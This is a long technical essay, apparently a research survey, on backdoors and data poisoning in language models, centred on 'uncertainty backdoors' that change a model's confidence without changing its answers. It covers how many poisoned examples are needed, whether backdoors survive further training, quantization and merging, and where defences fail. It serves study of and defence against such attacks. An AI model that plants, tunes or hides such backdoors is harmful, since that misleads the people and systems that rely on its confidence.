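Comparing how hard it is to raise and to lower confidence would also require changes of equal size. The natural scale is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because it tracks the model's scores. Raising confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the log-odds by about 1.7, and lowering it from 0.95 to 0.28 decreases them by about 3.9. If the sharpened copy reached its target in fewer training steps, it might be because its log-odds had to change less than half as much.

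## How many poisoned examples are needed

Zeng and colleagues trained each attacked model on 2,000 questions, half of them with the trigger. That was enough to install the backdoor, but they didn't look for the smallest number that would work. In several cases, researchers have installed ordinary backdoors with a few dozen poisoned examples, even in a much larger training set. Those numbers may not carry over, because an uncertainty backdoor requires the model to learn a whole distribution rather than a reply to copy.

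### Count, rate and steps

Discussions of poisoning often conflate the poison count, the poison rate, and the number of training steps. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set, and the poison rate is their share of the set. Each training step updates the model's weights once using a small batch of examples, so the number of steps depends on the batch size and on how many times training passes through the data.

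Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples (1%) are poisoned, and training makes one pass in batches of 32, which takes 313 steps. If the data are shuffled, about 86 of those steps include at least one poisoned example. If the poisoned examples sit next to each other, only four or five steps do. Shuffling therefore gives the model many more separate updates towards the backdoor, even though the count, the rate and the total number of steps stay the same.

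### The training curve in the 2024 study

The 2024 study used 1,000 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 50%, and two passes through the training data. To find out how many examples the attack needed, Zeng and colleagues measured its success rate at points while training one Qwen model with the "666" trigger. The success rate levelled off around step 1,000, which they equate with half a pass.

The paper doesn't give the batch size, but half a pass is 1,000 questions, so the two figures agree only if each step used a single question. In that case, the model had seen about 500 triggered questions, once each, when the curve levelled off, with three quarters of the training left. So this model probably needed closer to 500 triggered questions than 1,000, and the minimum could be lower still.

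However, the curve tracks an easy target, because the test counts any rise in entropy as a success. Since the success rate can't go above 100%, the distributions may have kept getting flatter long after the curve stopped moving. The curve also doesn't show when, or whether, the top answers settled. An attacker who wanted to push confidence below a particular threshold without changing any answers might have needed the rest of the training.

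The experiments also can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their rate, because half of the questions had the trigger in every run. They don't show what would happen if the same 1,000 triggered questions were a small part of a much larger set. Most work on backdoors uses rates of 5% or less. Das and colleagues explain that this reflects an attacker who has to hide a few examples in somebody else's data, and that a malicious model builder could poison a large part of the training set or even all of it. Zeng's attacker runs the training, so they don't need to hide the poisoned examples even at a rate of 50%.

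### A near-constant number in pretraining

The number of poisoned examples needed matters most in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

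They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The rest, all in the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary.

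The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest when each was trained on the standard amount for its size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

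Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t\Bigr)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the token at position $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens. A model choosing evenly among 50 tokens at every step would write text with a perplexity of 50. For each of 300 test prompts, the researchers compared the perplexity of continuations sampled with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a clear success, and the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training.

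This is the best-tested backdoor that makes a language model less certain. If the probabilities in the formula are the poisoned model's own, the logarithm of the perplexity of its sampled text is roughly the entropy of its next-token distribution. A perplexity of 200 corresponds to about 5.3 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for a four-option question. But the attack doesn't meet the other half of the definition of an uncertainty backdoor, because it also changes the text completely. Training on random tokens does nothing to keep the model's usual next token the most likely one. One test prompt ended with "ever increasing cost". The 13-billion-parameter model went on to write about healthcare services without the trigger, but wrote unrelated fragments with it, so anyone reading the output would see that something was wrong.

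Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples seen, except that the model needed to see more of them when each batch contained more. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so extra examples within one update help less. With batches of 1,024 examples, all poisoned, the attack worked well after four steps, which used more than 4,000 examples.

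### Replies to the result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* leaves open whether harder behaviours need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that a backdoor that makes a 13-billion-parameter model output gibberish doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a far larger model to steal data.

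There is some evidence that harder behaviours need more poisoned examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to install a complex behaviour, meant for AI agents, in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers tried 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish, and then 50,000. In both cases the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts at the end of training, even though the model had 32 attempts at each one. At a poison rate of 0.1%, which would be about 500,000 documents, it worked on 20%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the corpus stayed the same size, so here too the number of poisoned documents and the poison rate rose together.

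*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes a theoretical mechanism for why the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as clean data is added. It analyses a single artificial neuron to find how strong a trigger, $\alpha$, must be at a given poison rate, $\pi$. If the neuron can't learn new features from the data, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can, the strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, because the poison turns part of the neuron into a trigger detector. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 10,000 would then require a trigger 10 times as strong, instead of 100 times. The required strength still rises as the rate falls, so the formula fits a weak dependence on the amount of clean data better than no dependence.

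### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to what Zeng and colleagues did. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German when the trigger was present. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once the dataset contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The pattern was similar when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger.

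They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the poison count:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 37 when it is 100,000. The experiments needed 50 to 90, so the formula is a rough guide at best, and the paper warns that many other formulas could fit as well. The formula does suggest that the amount of clean data has little effect. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much more. Reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

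Other studies used different behaviours. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) added one trigger word to harmful prompts and paired them with only the reply "Sure". *SilentCall* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to make hidden calls to software tools, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) taught three models to recommend a chosen brand. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports thresholds for a small adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

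| Study | Poison count | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, replies in German | 50 to 90 | 5–9% of 1,000 examples, 0.05–0.09% of 100,000 | Success above 80% |
| Tan and colleagues, replies "Sure" | About 50 | 5% of 1,000 examples, 0.5% of 10,000 | "Sure" in nearly all triggered replies |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 15, then 19 | 2.7%, then 3.5% | Occasional success, then about half |
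| Li and colleagues, *AutoBackdoor* | 10, then 200 | 1%, then 20% | Success 31–61%, then 94–96% |
| *SilentCall* | Below 750, then about 1,000 | Up to 49% at a count of 750 | No run reached 90%, then many did |

The GPT-3.5, "Sure" and *SilentCall* experiments varied the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate independently, and in all three the number mattered more. The brand experiment can't separate the two effects because its training set always had 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples needed ranges from under 20 to about 1,000 across experiments. Some of that spread must come from the behaviours, but the models, learning rates and definitions of success also differ. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, with no special words, and 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%, so an unusual trigger doesn't seem to raise the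 number needed by much.

Even for one behaviour and one model, the number of poisoned examples doesn't determine how well a backdoor works. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fixed the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples, and changed only which examples were poisoned. The backdoor's success rate on new inputs ranged from 3% to 80%. Zeng and colleagues report one training run per setting, so another 1,000 triggered questions from the same sources might have given noticeably different results, particularly for accuracy.

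Clean examples are still needed to keep the backdoor confined to triggered inputs. In the *SilentCall* runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor showed it on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. The 2024 study used equal numbers of clean and poisoned questions, which is the minimum share of clean examples in that range. An uncertainty backdoor trained with too few clean questions would presumably make the model less confident about everything.

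### One label or a whole distribution

The fine-tuning attacks in the table use poisoned examples with ordinary replies, so anyone who can add examples to a training set could supply them. Zeng and colleagues instead give the model a complete target distribution for each triggered question, which requires control of the loss. Whether the low counts above apply to uncertainty backdoors depends partly on whether ordinary replies can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer.

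In principle they can. Suppose the labels on triggered questions vary, and option $i$ is the label with probability $q_i$. The average cross-entropy loss is then

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p).$$

The entropy of the labels, $H(q)$, doesn't depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by bringing the model's distribution $p$ closer to $q$. Cross-entropy therefore drives probabilities towards label frequencies. If the training answer to a question is "yes" 70% of the time, the model learns to give "yes" a probability of about 0.7. In the gibberish backdoor, likewise, each label is a single random token, and the model learns to spread its probability only because the labels follow no pattern.

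Comparing 250 poisoned documents with 250 multiple-choice questions is misleading. A poisoned document contains 650 random tokens on average, and each is a label, so 250 documents supply more than 160,000 labels, while 250 questions supply 250.

A single label also carries less information about a distribution than a full target does. The table shows the slope of the loss with respect to the top answer's score, for a target that gives that answer a probability of 0.27. The training step lowers the score when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative.

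| Model's confidence now | Full target | Label is the top answer (27% of the time) | Label is another option (73%) | Average over labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.66 | −0.07 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 0.27 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

The averages match, as the formula requires. While the model is still confident, single labels work almost as well as full targets, because nearly three quarters of them produce large updates in the right direction and the rest produce only small updates in the opposite direction. Once the model reaches the target, full targets stop changing its confidence, but single labels keep moving it up and down.

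Sampling noise in the labels matters most for the same-answer condition. When the top answer leads by only 0.27 to 0.243, it takes nearly 3,000 labels for that lead to show up clearly in their frequencies. A full target distribution includes the lead on every question. With a milder target, such as 0.40 against 0.20, fewer than 60 labels would show the lead, but the drop in confidence would also be smaller. These figures only describe how much the labels reveal. A real model starts with a strong preference for its own answer, so it needs to keep a lead rather than learn one from the labels.

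Single labels are also ambiguous. If a model is trained on a triggered question labelled with a wrong letter, it can lower the loss by becoming less sure on triggered questions generally, or by memorizing that letter for that question. Repeated passes through a small dataset favour memorizing. A full target distribution prevents this, because a model that puts all its probability on one letter is as far from the target as possible.

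Rabanser and colleagues expect data-only versions of Mirage to be harder to tune and to risk lowering accuracy, and the slopes suggest why. An attacker using a special loss sets the final confidence directly, but with labels alone the final confidence also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and chance, and every mislabelled example trains the model away from the right answer. The image classifiers that Taghavi and Mirzaei trained on mislabelled copies were much less accurate on triggered images than on clean ones.

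An outsider who supplies only data also couldn't control the rest of the training, which can change answers by itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples without poison, and its score on 100 easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because the model had trouble replying with a letter. A poisoned copy scored 75%. To tell whether a backdoor had left the answers unchanged, a tester would therefore need to compare the poisoned model with one trained on the same data without the poison, rather than with the original model.

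### Does an uncertainty backdoor need more?

These backdoors may need more poisoned examples, partly because the trigger doesn't indicate which letter to choose. In many ordinary backdoors, the trigger alone determines the output, such as "Sure" or a particular brand, so the model can ignore the question. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) show how much this can matter by comparing correct and incorrect labels in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. They trained a small model to judge whether reviews were positive, and planted a phrase that should make it answer "positive" every time.

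An attack that added the trigger phrase only to correctly labelled positive reviews had to poison 4% to 5% of them for a moderate to high success rate. At 5%, or 181 reviews, it succeeded 99% of the time on film reviews from the same source. When the phrase was added to negative reviews relabelled as "positive", 0.5% was enough on the same dataset, and 20 examples were enough on another. The text of a correctly labelled review already predicts its label, so the model gains little from learning the phrase. A sharpening backdoor made from the model's own answers would have the same problem, because the question already predicts the answer.

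An uncertainty backdoor may instead need fewer poisoned examples, because the change it makes is simple. The model already has an answer, and shrinking the gaps between its scores works the same way on every question, much like raising the temperature. A model that learned this one adjustment wouldn't need to learn a separate distribution for each question. The transfer results from the 2024 study support this, since the trigger also raised uncertainty on nearly all of the medical questions in three of the four models. Full target distributions also help, since each one carries more information than an ordinary label.

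I think both arguments are right, but about different parts of the attack. Lowering confidence seems to take few poisoned examples. The 2024 curve levelled off after about 500 triggered questions, which is within the range for ordinary backdoors, and it might have levelled off earlier with a higher learning rate. Keeping the answers unchanged probably takes more examples. After training on 1,000 triggered questions with full targets, Qwen became less certain on nearly all of the questions in medicine, a new subject, but it also got far fewer of them right, so the protection of its answers had not carried over.

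A useful experiment would therefore measure both the poison count at which confidence reliably drops below a deferral threshold and the count at which the top answers stop changing. Because success varied so much in *Pick Your Poison*, it would need several different sets of questions at each count. It would also have to vary the poison count while holding the number of clean questions fixed, and then vary the number of clean questions while holding the poison count fixed, since the 2024 runs did neither.

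## Whether the backdoor survives further training

People who obtain a backdoored model may fine-tune it on their own data, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or combine its weights with another model's. Any of these could weaken the backdoor by accident, and a cautious user might try to remove it on purpose. Only one published experiment appears to test whether an uncertainty backdoor survives such changes. The rest of the evidence comes from backdoors that change a model's text.

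### The direct test

Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on the Mistral-7B model that they had attacked with "666".

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Trains the model on 2,000 new questions | 100% |
| ONION | Deletes words that raise the perplexity of the prompt | 98% |
| Pruning | Removes 20% of the weights, choosing those close to zero | 76.8% |

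They conclude that existing defences have very limited effect, but they tested only one model, one trigger and one amount of clean data. The 2,000 new questions match the size of the attack's training set, and a company that adapts a model to its business might use many times more. The paper doesn't give the learning rate, the number of passes or the model's accuracy after any of the defences.

The success rate also can't show whether the effect shrank, because it counts any rise in uncertainty, however small. In the Louvre illustration, confidence is 0.93 without the trigger and 0.27 with it. If clean fine-tuning had halved the trigger's effect on the scores, the triggered confidence would have risen to 0.69. If it had removed nine tenths of the effect, the triggered confidence would have risen to 0.90. Entropy would still have been higher with the trigger in both cases, so the success rate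 would have stayed at 100%, even though most deferral systems would treat 0.90 and 0.93 alike.

ONION changes the prompt and not the model, so its result isn't evidence about whether the backdoor survives further training. The result is still surprising, because ONION is designed to remove stray strings like "666", and removing the trigger every time would have given the attacked model nearly clean prompts. ONION may have left "666" in place because a multiple-choice prompt already contains many short fragments that don't read like prose. It may also have deleted ordinary words, which could raise entropy regardless of the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often it removed the trigger.

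Pruning had the largest effect. If the 76.8% comes from the entropy test, where chance gives about 50%, it is consistent with a trigger that still worked reliably on about 54% of the questions and did nothing on the rest. The same figure appears elsewhere in the paper as Mistral's success rate with the chain-of-thought prompt, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

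Clean fine-tuning corrects only behaviour that appears on the training data. If the data never contain the trigger, the model never produces a flattened distribution during training, so the loss never penalizes one. Suppose a defender trains the model to match the original model's distribution $p_0$ on clean questions, with $D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$ as the loss. Its slope with respect to the score of option $i$ is

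$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_\theta(i \mid x) - p_0(i \mid x).$$

A well-made backdoor leaves the clean distributions as they were, so this slope is close to zero for every option and the defender's training hardly changes the weights. Zeng and colleagues describe their clean fine-tuning as bringing the answer distributions back in line with the original ones, so it may have had little to correct. A defender who could record the original distributions would presumably have the original model too, and could use that instead.

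The hand-built switch that Rabanser and colleagues describe is an extreme case. Its combining neuron outputs zero for every input outside the chosen region, so no correction from those inputs reaches the switch. Clean training could run indefinitely without changing it, unless it also shrinks all weights a little at each step, as many training recipes do.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence from language models for the argument. They planted backdoors that responded to three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle", by making models switch to French, write in capitals or print a fixed sentence. They then trained the models for 20 more updates, each on 1,024 passages of text. When none of the passages contained a trigger, the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B kept working. When 1% of them (about 205 of 20,480) contained one trigger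 followed by ordinary text, the training suppressed that backdoor. So the examples with the trigger made the difference, but 20 updates is a short run and is weak evidence about what months of further training would do.

### How clean training can erase one anyway

Unlike the hand-built switch, a backdoor installed by training uses weights that also process ordinary text. Clean fine-tuning with ordinary labels always changes those weights a little, even when the model is already confident in the correct answer. Thousands of these updates can disrupt what the model learned about the trigger, a side effect researchers call forgetting.

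Further training can remove a backdoor almost completely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean film-review data cut the success rate of a simple inserted trigger to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. These models are much smaller than the ones Zeng and colleagues attacked, and the backdoor changed the predicted label, not just the model's confidence.

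Clean data may also contain something close to the trigger. The phrase "The answer is", one of the triggers in the 2024 study, is common in question-and-answer data. A developer who fine-tuned on prompts ending with it would unknowingly train the model to answer triggered questions normally, and each such example would strongly raise any confidence that the backdoor had flattened. The same applies to a backdoor aimed at a group, such as loan applicants under 35. Any representative set of applications includes them, and their ordinary labels would teach the model to be about as confident in its decisions about them as the data justify. Such a backdoor would probably last only as long as the clean data left the group out.

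"666" is much rarer, but a backdoored model can also respond to text that only resembles its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a long random string. The model then complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", a word that wasn't in the training data, compared with 5% of those without any trigger. If a model with an uncertainty backdoor also responds to strings that resemble its trigger, further training on clean data full of product codes and serial numbers might gradually weaken the backdoor.

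Further training could make a sharpening backdoor seem forgotten when it isn't harmless, because ordinary fine-tuning raises confidence too. If it raised confidence on clean questions from 0.55 to 0.97, the trigger would no longer make any difference, and someone comparing triggered and clean questions would conclude that the backdoor was gone. But the doubtful answers would now pass the deferral threshold with or without the trigger.

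### Why one temperature can't repair the damage

Someone who notices that a model has become badly calibrated might recalibrate it with temperature scaling, which applies the same temperature $T$ to clean and triggered questions. Suppose the trigger has flattened a question to (0.27, 0.25, 0.25, 0.23) and the defender wants to restore the confidence to 0.93. The required temperature solves

$$\frac{0.27^{1/T}}{0.27^{1/T} + 2 \times 0.25^{1/T} + 0.23^{1/T}} = 0.93,$$

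which gives $T \approx 1/43$. (If the other three options were exactly equal, it would be about 1/35.) The table applies the same temperature to other questions.

| Question | Answer distribution before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered, right answer narrowly ahead | 0.27, 0.25, 0.25, 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Triggered, wrong answer narrowly ahead | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Clean, nearly tied | 0.31, 0.30, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.80 |
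| Clean, doubtful | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | Above 0.9999 |
| Clean, confident | 0.93, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | Practically 1 |

The repair makes the model nearly certain of almost every clean answer, so a model that gets 60% of clean questions right would have an ECE close to 0.40. The repair also turns a slight preference for a wrong answer on a triggered question into a confident mistake.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger would choose the temperature using clean questions. Most models are overconfident, so this temperature would usually be above 1, which would flatten the model's probabilities on triggered questions further. The temperature of 8.7 that Mariya fitted for Qwen would lower the triggered confidence in the first row from 0.27 to 0.25.

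Some recalibration methods replace each range of confidence values with the accuracy measured in that range. They could raise a confidence of 0.27 to something like 0.64, but only if the calibration data included triggered questions. They would also raise the confidence of doubtful answers to clean questions in the same range. Applying a temperature only when the trigger was present would avoid this, but anyone who could identify the trigger could also train the backdoor away.

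### *Sleeper Agents* and later tests

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) is the usual reference for the claim that backdoors survive further training. Its backdoors included one that made a model write exploitable code. According to a summary by Bouger and colleagues, the paper found that backdoors can persist through standard safety training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This training targets what a model writes, so the finding is not direct evidence about backdoors that change only the probabilities behind an answer.

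Later tests of other backdoors show that persistence varies greatly. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to respond to a single word, to a phrase about the current year modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, or to a whole paragraph. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The table gives the backdoors' success rates before and after this fine-tuning, in percent.

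| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 90.2 → 1.6 | 88.4 → 78.6 | 98.0 → 86.0 |
| Phrase | 96.6 → 22.8 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 84.7 |
| Paragraph | 100 → 100 | 94.5 → 92.3 | 100 → 98.0 |

Clean training didn't weaken the backdoor triggered by a phrase in Llama, but in Mistral that backdoor lost three quarters of its success. Clean training in Mistral also nearly eliminated the backdoor triggered by one word and didn't affect the one triggered by a paragraph, so the trigger can matter as much as the model.

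These results also make the 100% from the 2024 study harder to interpret. Both experiments used Mistral-7B and a short inserted string, yet the text backdoor almost vanished and the uncertainty backdoor seemed untouched. Uncertainty backdoors may be more durable, perhaps because training towards a full distribution on 1,000 triggered questions installs them more firmly. But the studies also trained on different data and measured success differently. Lin and colleagues count a success only when the model produces the attacker's response, so their rate falls if the backdoor weakens, while Zeng and colleagues' rate could stay at 100%.

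The most realistic test design so far comes from work on coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes backdoors in three Qwen models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. The developer first trains each model for 3,000 updates on successful examples and then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The attacker never sees the developer's data. Measuring the backdoor after each stage shows how much of it was lost in the first and whether it changed in the second. A similar test of an uncertainty backdoor would need to measure confidence on triggered inputs after each stage and compare it with that of a model without the backdoor that had gone through the same training. Reinforcement learning could matter because it doesn't train the model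 towards labelled answers, but its effect on an uncertainty backdoor is unknown.

### Compression, merging and distillation

Quantization stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Iwahana and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits per weight and measured how often a trigger still made it comply with harmful requests. The rate fell from 84% to 83% for a random string, from 93% to 88% for Shakespearean style and from 78% to 69% for an unusual sentence structure. They also pruned half of the weights that LoRA had added, about 0.15% of all the model's weights, and the rates fell by 1 to 9 points. Zeng and colleagues removed a much larger share of the model, which may partly explain the larger drop they found.

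Nobody appears to have quantized a model with an uncertainty backdoor. Rounding the weights might change the model's answers before it weakened the backdoor's flattening of the probabilities, because a small error could reverse the order of two nearly tied options while barely changing the entropy.

Lin and colleagues tested two ways of combining a backdoored model with other models. In Fine-Mixing, the defender mixes the backdoored weights with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes the result. For distillation, they used Neural Attention Distillation, which trains the model to imitate a teacher model's internal attention patterns. The table gives the average success rate over the three triggers, in percent.

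| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Distillation | 60.1 | 55.3 | 89.3 |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |

Fine-Mixing works much better, but the defender needs clean weights for the same kind of model. It could plausibly weaken an uncertainty backdoor too, because mixing dilutes whatever the attacker's training changed, including the model's probabilities. The model might end up with an intermediate confidence, such as the 0.69 in the Louvre example, and whether that was low enough to trigger a deferral would depend on the system's threshold.

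### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Several recent methods remove an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and then training it away. Iwahana and colleagues first teach the model to comply with harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", using 200 examples. They then train it to refuse the same kind of request with "BadMagic" still in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of an unknown backdoor triggered by a random string from 84% to 1%, and of one with a Shakespearean trigger from 93% to 7%. They propose that this works because the known and unknown backdoors change the model's internal activity in similar ways, so undoing one change undoes much of the other.

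The method depends on the planted and unknown backdoors having the same aim. When the planted backdoor made the model insult the user, removing it barely affected a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. A defender who planted either kind would therefore probably miss an uncertainty backdoor. The test for success would also miss it, because it only checks for words that signal a refusal. To target uncertainty, a defender could plant a known trigger that flattens the answer distribution, then train the model to give its usual distribution when that trigger appears. Nobody appears to have tried this, and backdoors that sharpen the distribution would need a separate planted backdoor.

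In a related experiment on AI agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) planted a backdoor with a harmless response and then removed it. Planting it erased about 56% of the original backdoors over 115 experiments, and removing it eliminated almost all the others. When the agents had up to four backdoors, planting erased only about 36% of them, but removing one known backdoor still eliminated 52 of the 60 that had survived with it. These methods act on a response that the trigger produces, so the results are not direct evidence about a trigger that does not change the response.

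Bouger and colleagues found that removing one known backdoor can suppress others, even when they do different things. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the trigger for German, upper case or lower case also suppressed the trigger for French. The backdoors that printed "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" mostly survived the removal of others. Removal transferred better when the internal changes it caused were closer to those needed to remove the other backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating these changes and the other backdoor's remaining success rate averaged 0.93. But calculating the distance requires removing the other backdoor first, so a defender can't use it to check for a backdoor they haven't found.

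Bouger and colleagues' removal training pairs a trigger with the text that would normally follow it, which raises the probability of normal answers and so might counteract flattening. But they judged success on 25 tokens of greedily decoded text, which a perfect uncertainty backdoor would leave unchanged. Their triggers were all strings of three rare words, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that pattern, which would help against "666" more than against "The answer is".

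Lin and colleagues' own method, Locphylax, relies most explicitly on a changed response. They published it in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing. The defender plants two triggers that make the model write a harmless fixed sentence, and adds a loss that pulls the model's internal states for the two triggers together. The unknown trigger then tends to produce the same sentence, an effect they call answer overwriting. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers to the planted triggers, which largely removes the unknown backdoor along with the planted ones. The average attack success rate fell to 5.9% for Mistral, 2.9% for Llama and 4.4% for Qwen.

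An uncertainty backdoor doesn't produce an attacker's sentence that a defense could overwrite. Locphylax might still affect it, because a model computes its scores from its last internal state, and a trigger that flattens the scores must change that state. It is unknown whether that change would group with those caused by the planted triggers. A defender would have to measure probabilities to find out, because the method's success rate counts only how often the model gives the attacker's response.

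Trying to remove a backdoor that has already been identified can change the model's answers. Gradient ascent, a common method, raises the loss on poisoned examples so that the model unlearns their labels. If those labels are the model's original answers, as they are for the flattened questions in the 2024 study, this lowers the probability of those answers. When the top answer leads by only 0.27 to 0.25, even a small update would change it, which the attack had avoided doing.

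Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) propose a loss better suited to uncertainty backdoors in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. For each clean input, they make a copy with the trigger and train the model to give the same answer distribution to both. With $p$ for the clean distribution and $q$ for the triggered one, the loss includes

$$D(p \,\|\, q) + D(q \,\|\, p),$$

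which penalizes a change in confidence even when the top answer stays the same. For the Louvre illustration, $D(p \,\|\, q)$ alone is about 0.99. They also cite a standard bound, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far any probability can differ between the two distributions:

$$|p_i - q_i| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

If training brought the divergence down to 0.01, the trigger could change the model's confidence by at most about 0.07. The model could match the two distributions by spreading its probability more evenly across the answers to clean questions. To discourage this, the method also trains the model on clean labels in the ordinary way and penalizes it for moving far from its starting weights.

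Chapagain and colleagues tested the method on classification tasks with backdoors that changed the label, in 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. It did best in 30 by their main criteria. They measured labels and accuracy, not confidence, so its effect on an uncertainty backdoor is still only predicted from the loss. The method also needs an estimate of the trigger, which they got by finding clusters of suspicious examples in the poisoned training data, and someone who downloads only the finished model doesn't have those data.

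## How a backdoored model reaches its users

An uncertainty backdoor does harm only if other people use the model, the trigger appears in their prompts, and software or a person acts on the model's probabilities. The table lists the main ways a tampered model could reach its users.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Who supplies the trigger later | Evidence for uncertainty backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
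| Published checkpoint or adapter | Data, loss and weights | The attacker, an accomplice, or a developer who uses the trigger by accident | Zeng and colleagues installed one, but didn't publish it through a hub |
| Fine-tuning service with a dishonest provider | Everything, including the software that serves the model | The provider, or ordinary users | None |
| Fine-tuning service with a dishonest customer | Data, and sometimes the loss | The customer, or users of the customer's product | None |
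| Fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset | Some of the data | Anyone whose text reaches the finished product | None |
| Poisoned public text | A tiny part of the pretraining data | Anyone whose text reaches a product built on the model | None that keeps the answer the same |

### Published checkpoints and adapters

Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, or to Ollama, which offers models that people run on their own computers. Hasan and Hossain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that the person who downloads such a model usually can't inspect its training data or compare it with the original weights. The 2024 attack fits this route best because it needs its own loss function.

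Many people share adapters instead of whole models. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, which describes what an attacker can do by publishing one. The attacker chooses the training data and the loss, tests the adapter before publishing it, and writes its description. The attacker can't change the base model, whose files anyone can verify, or the software that the victim builds around the adapter. The attacker also can't put text into the victim's own prompts, so the trigger has to arrive another way.

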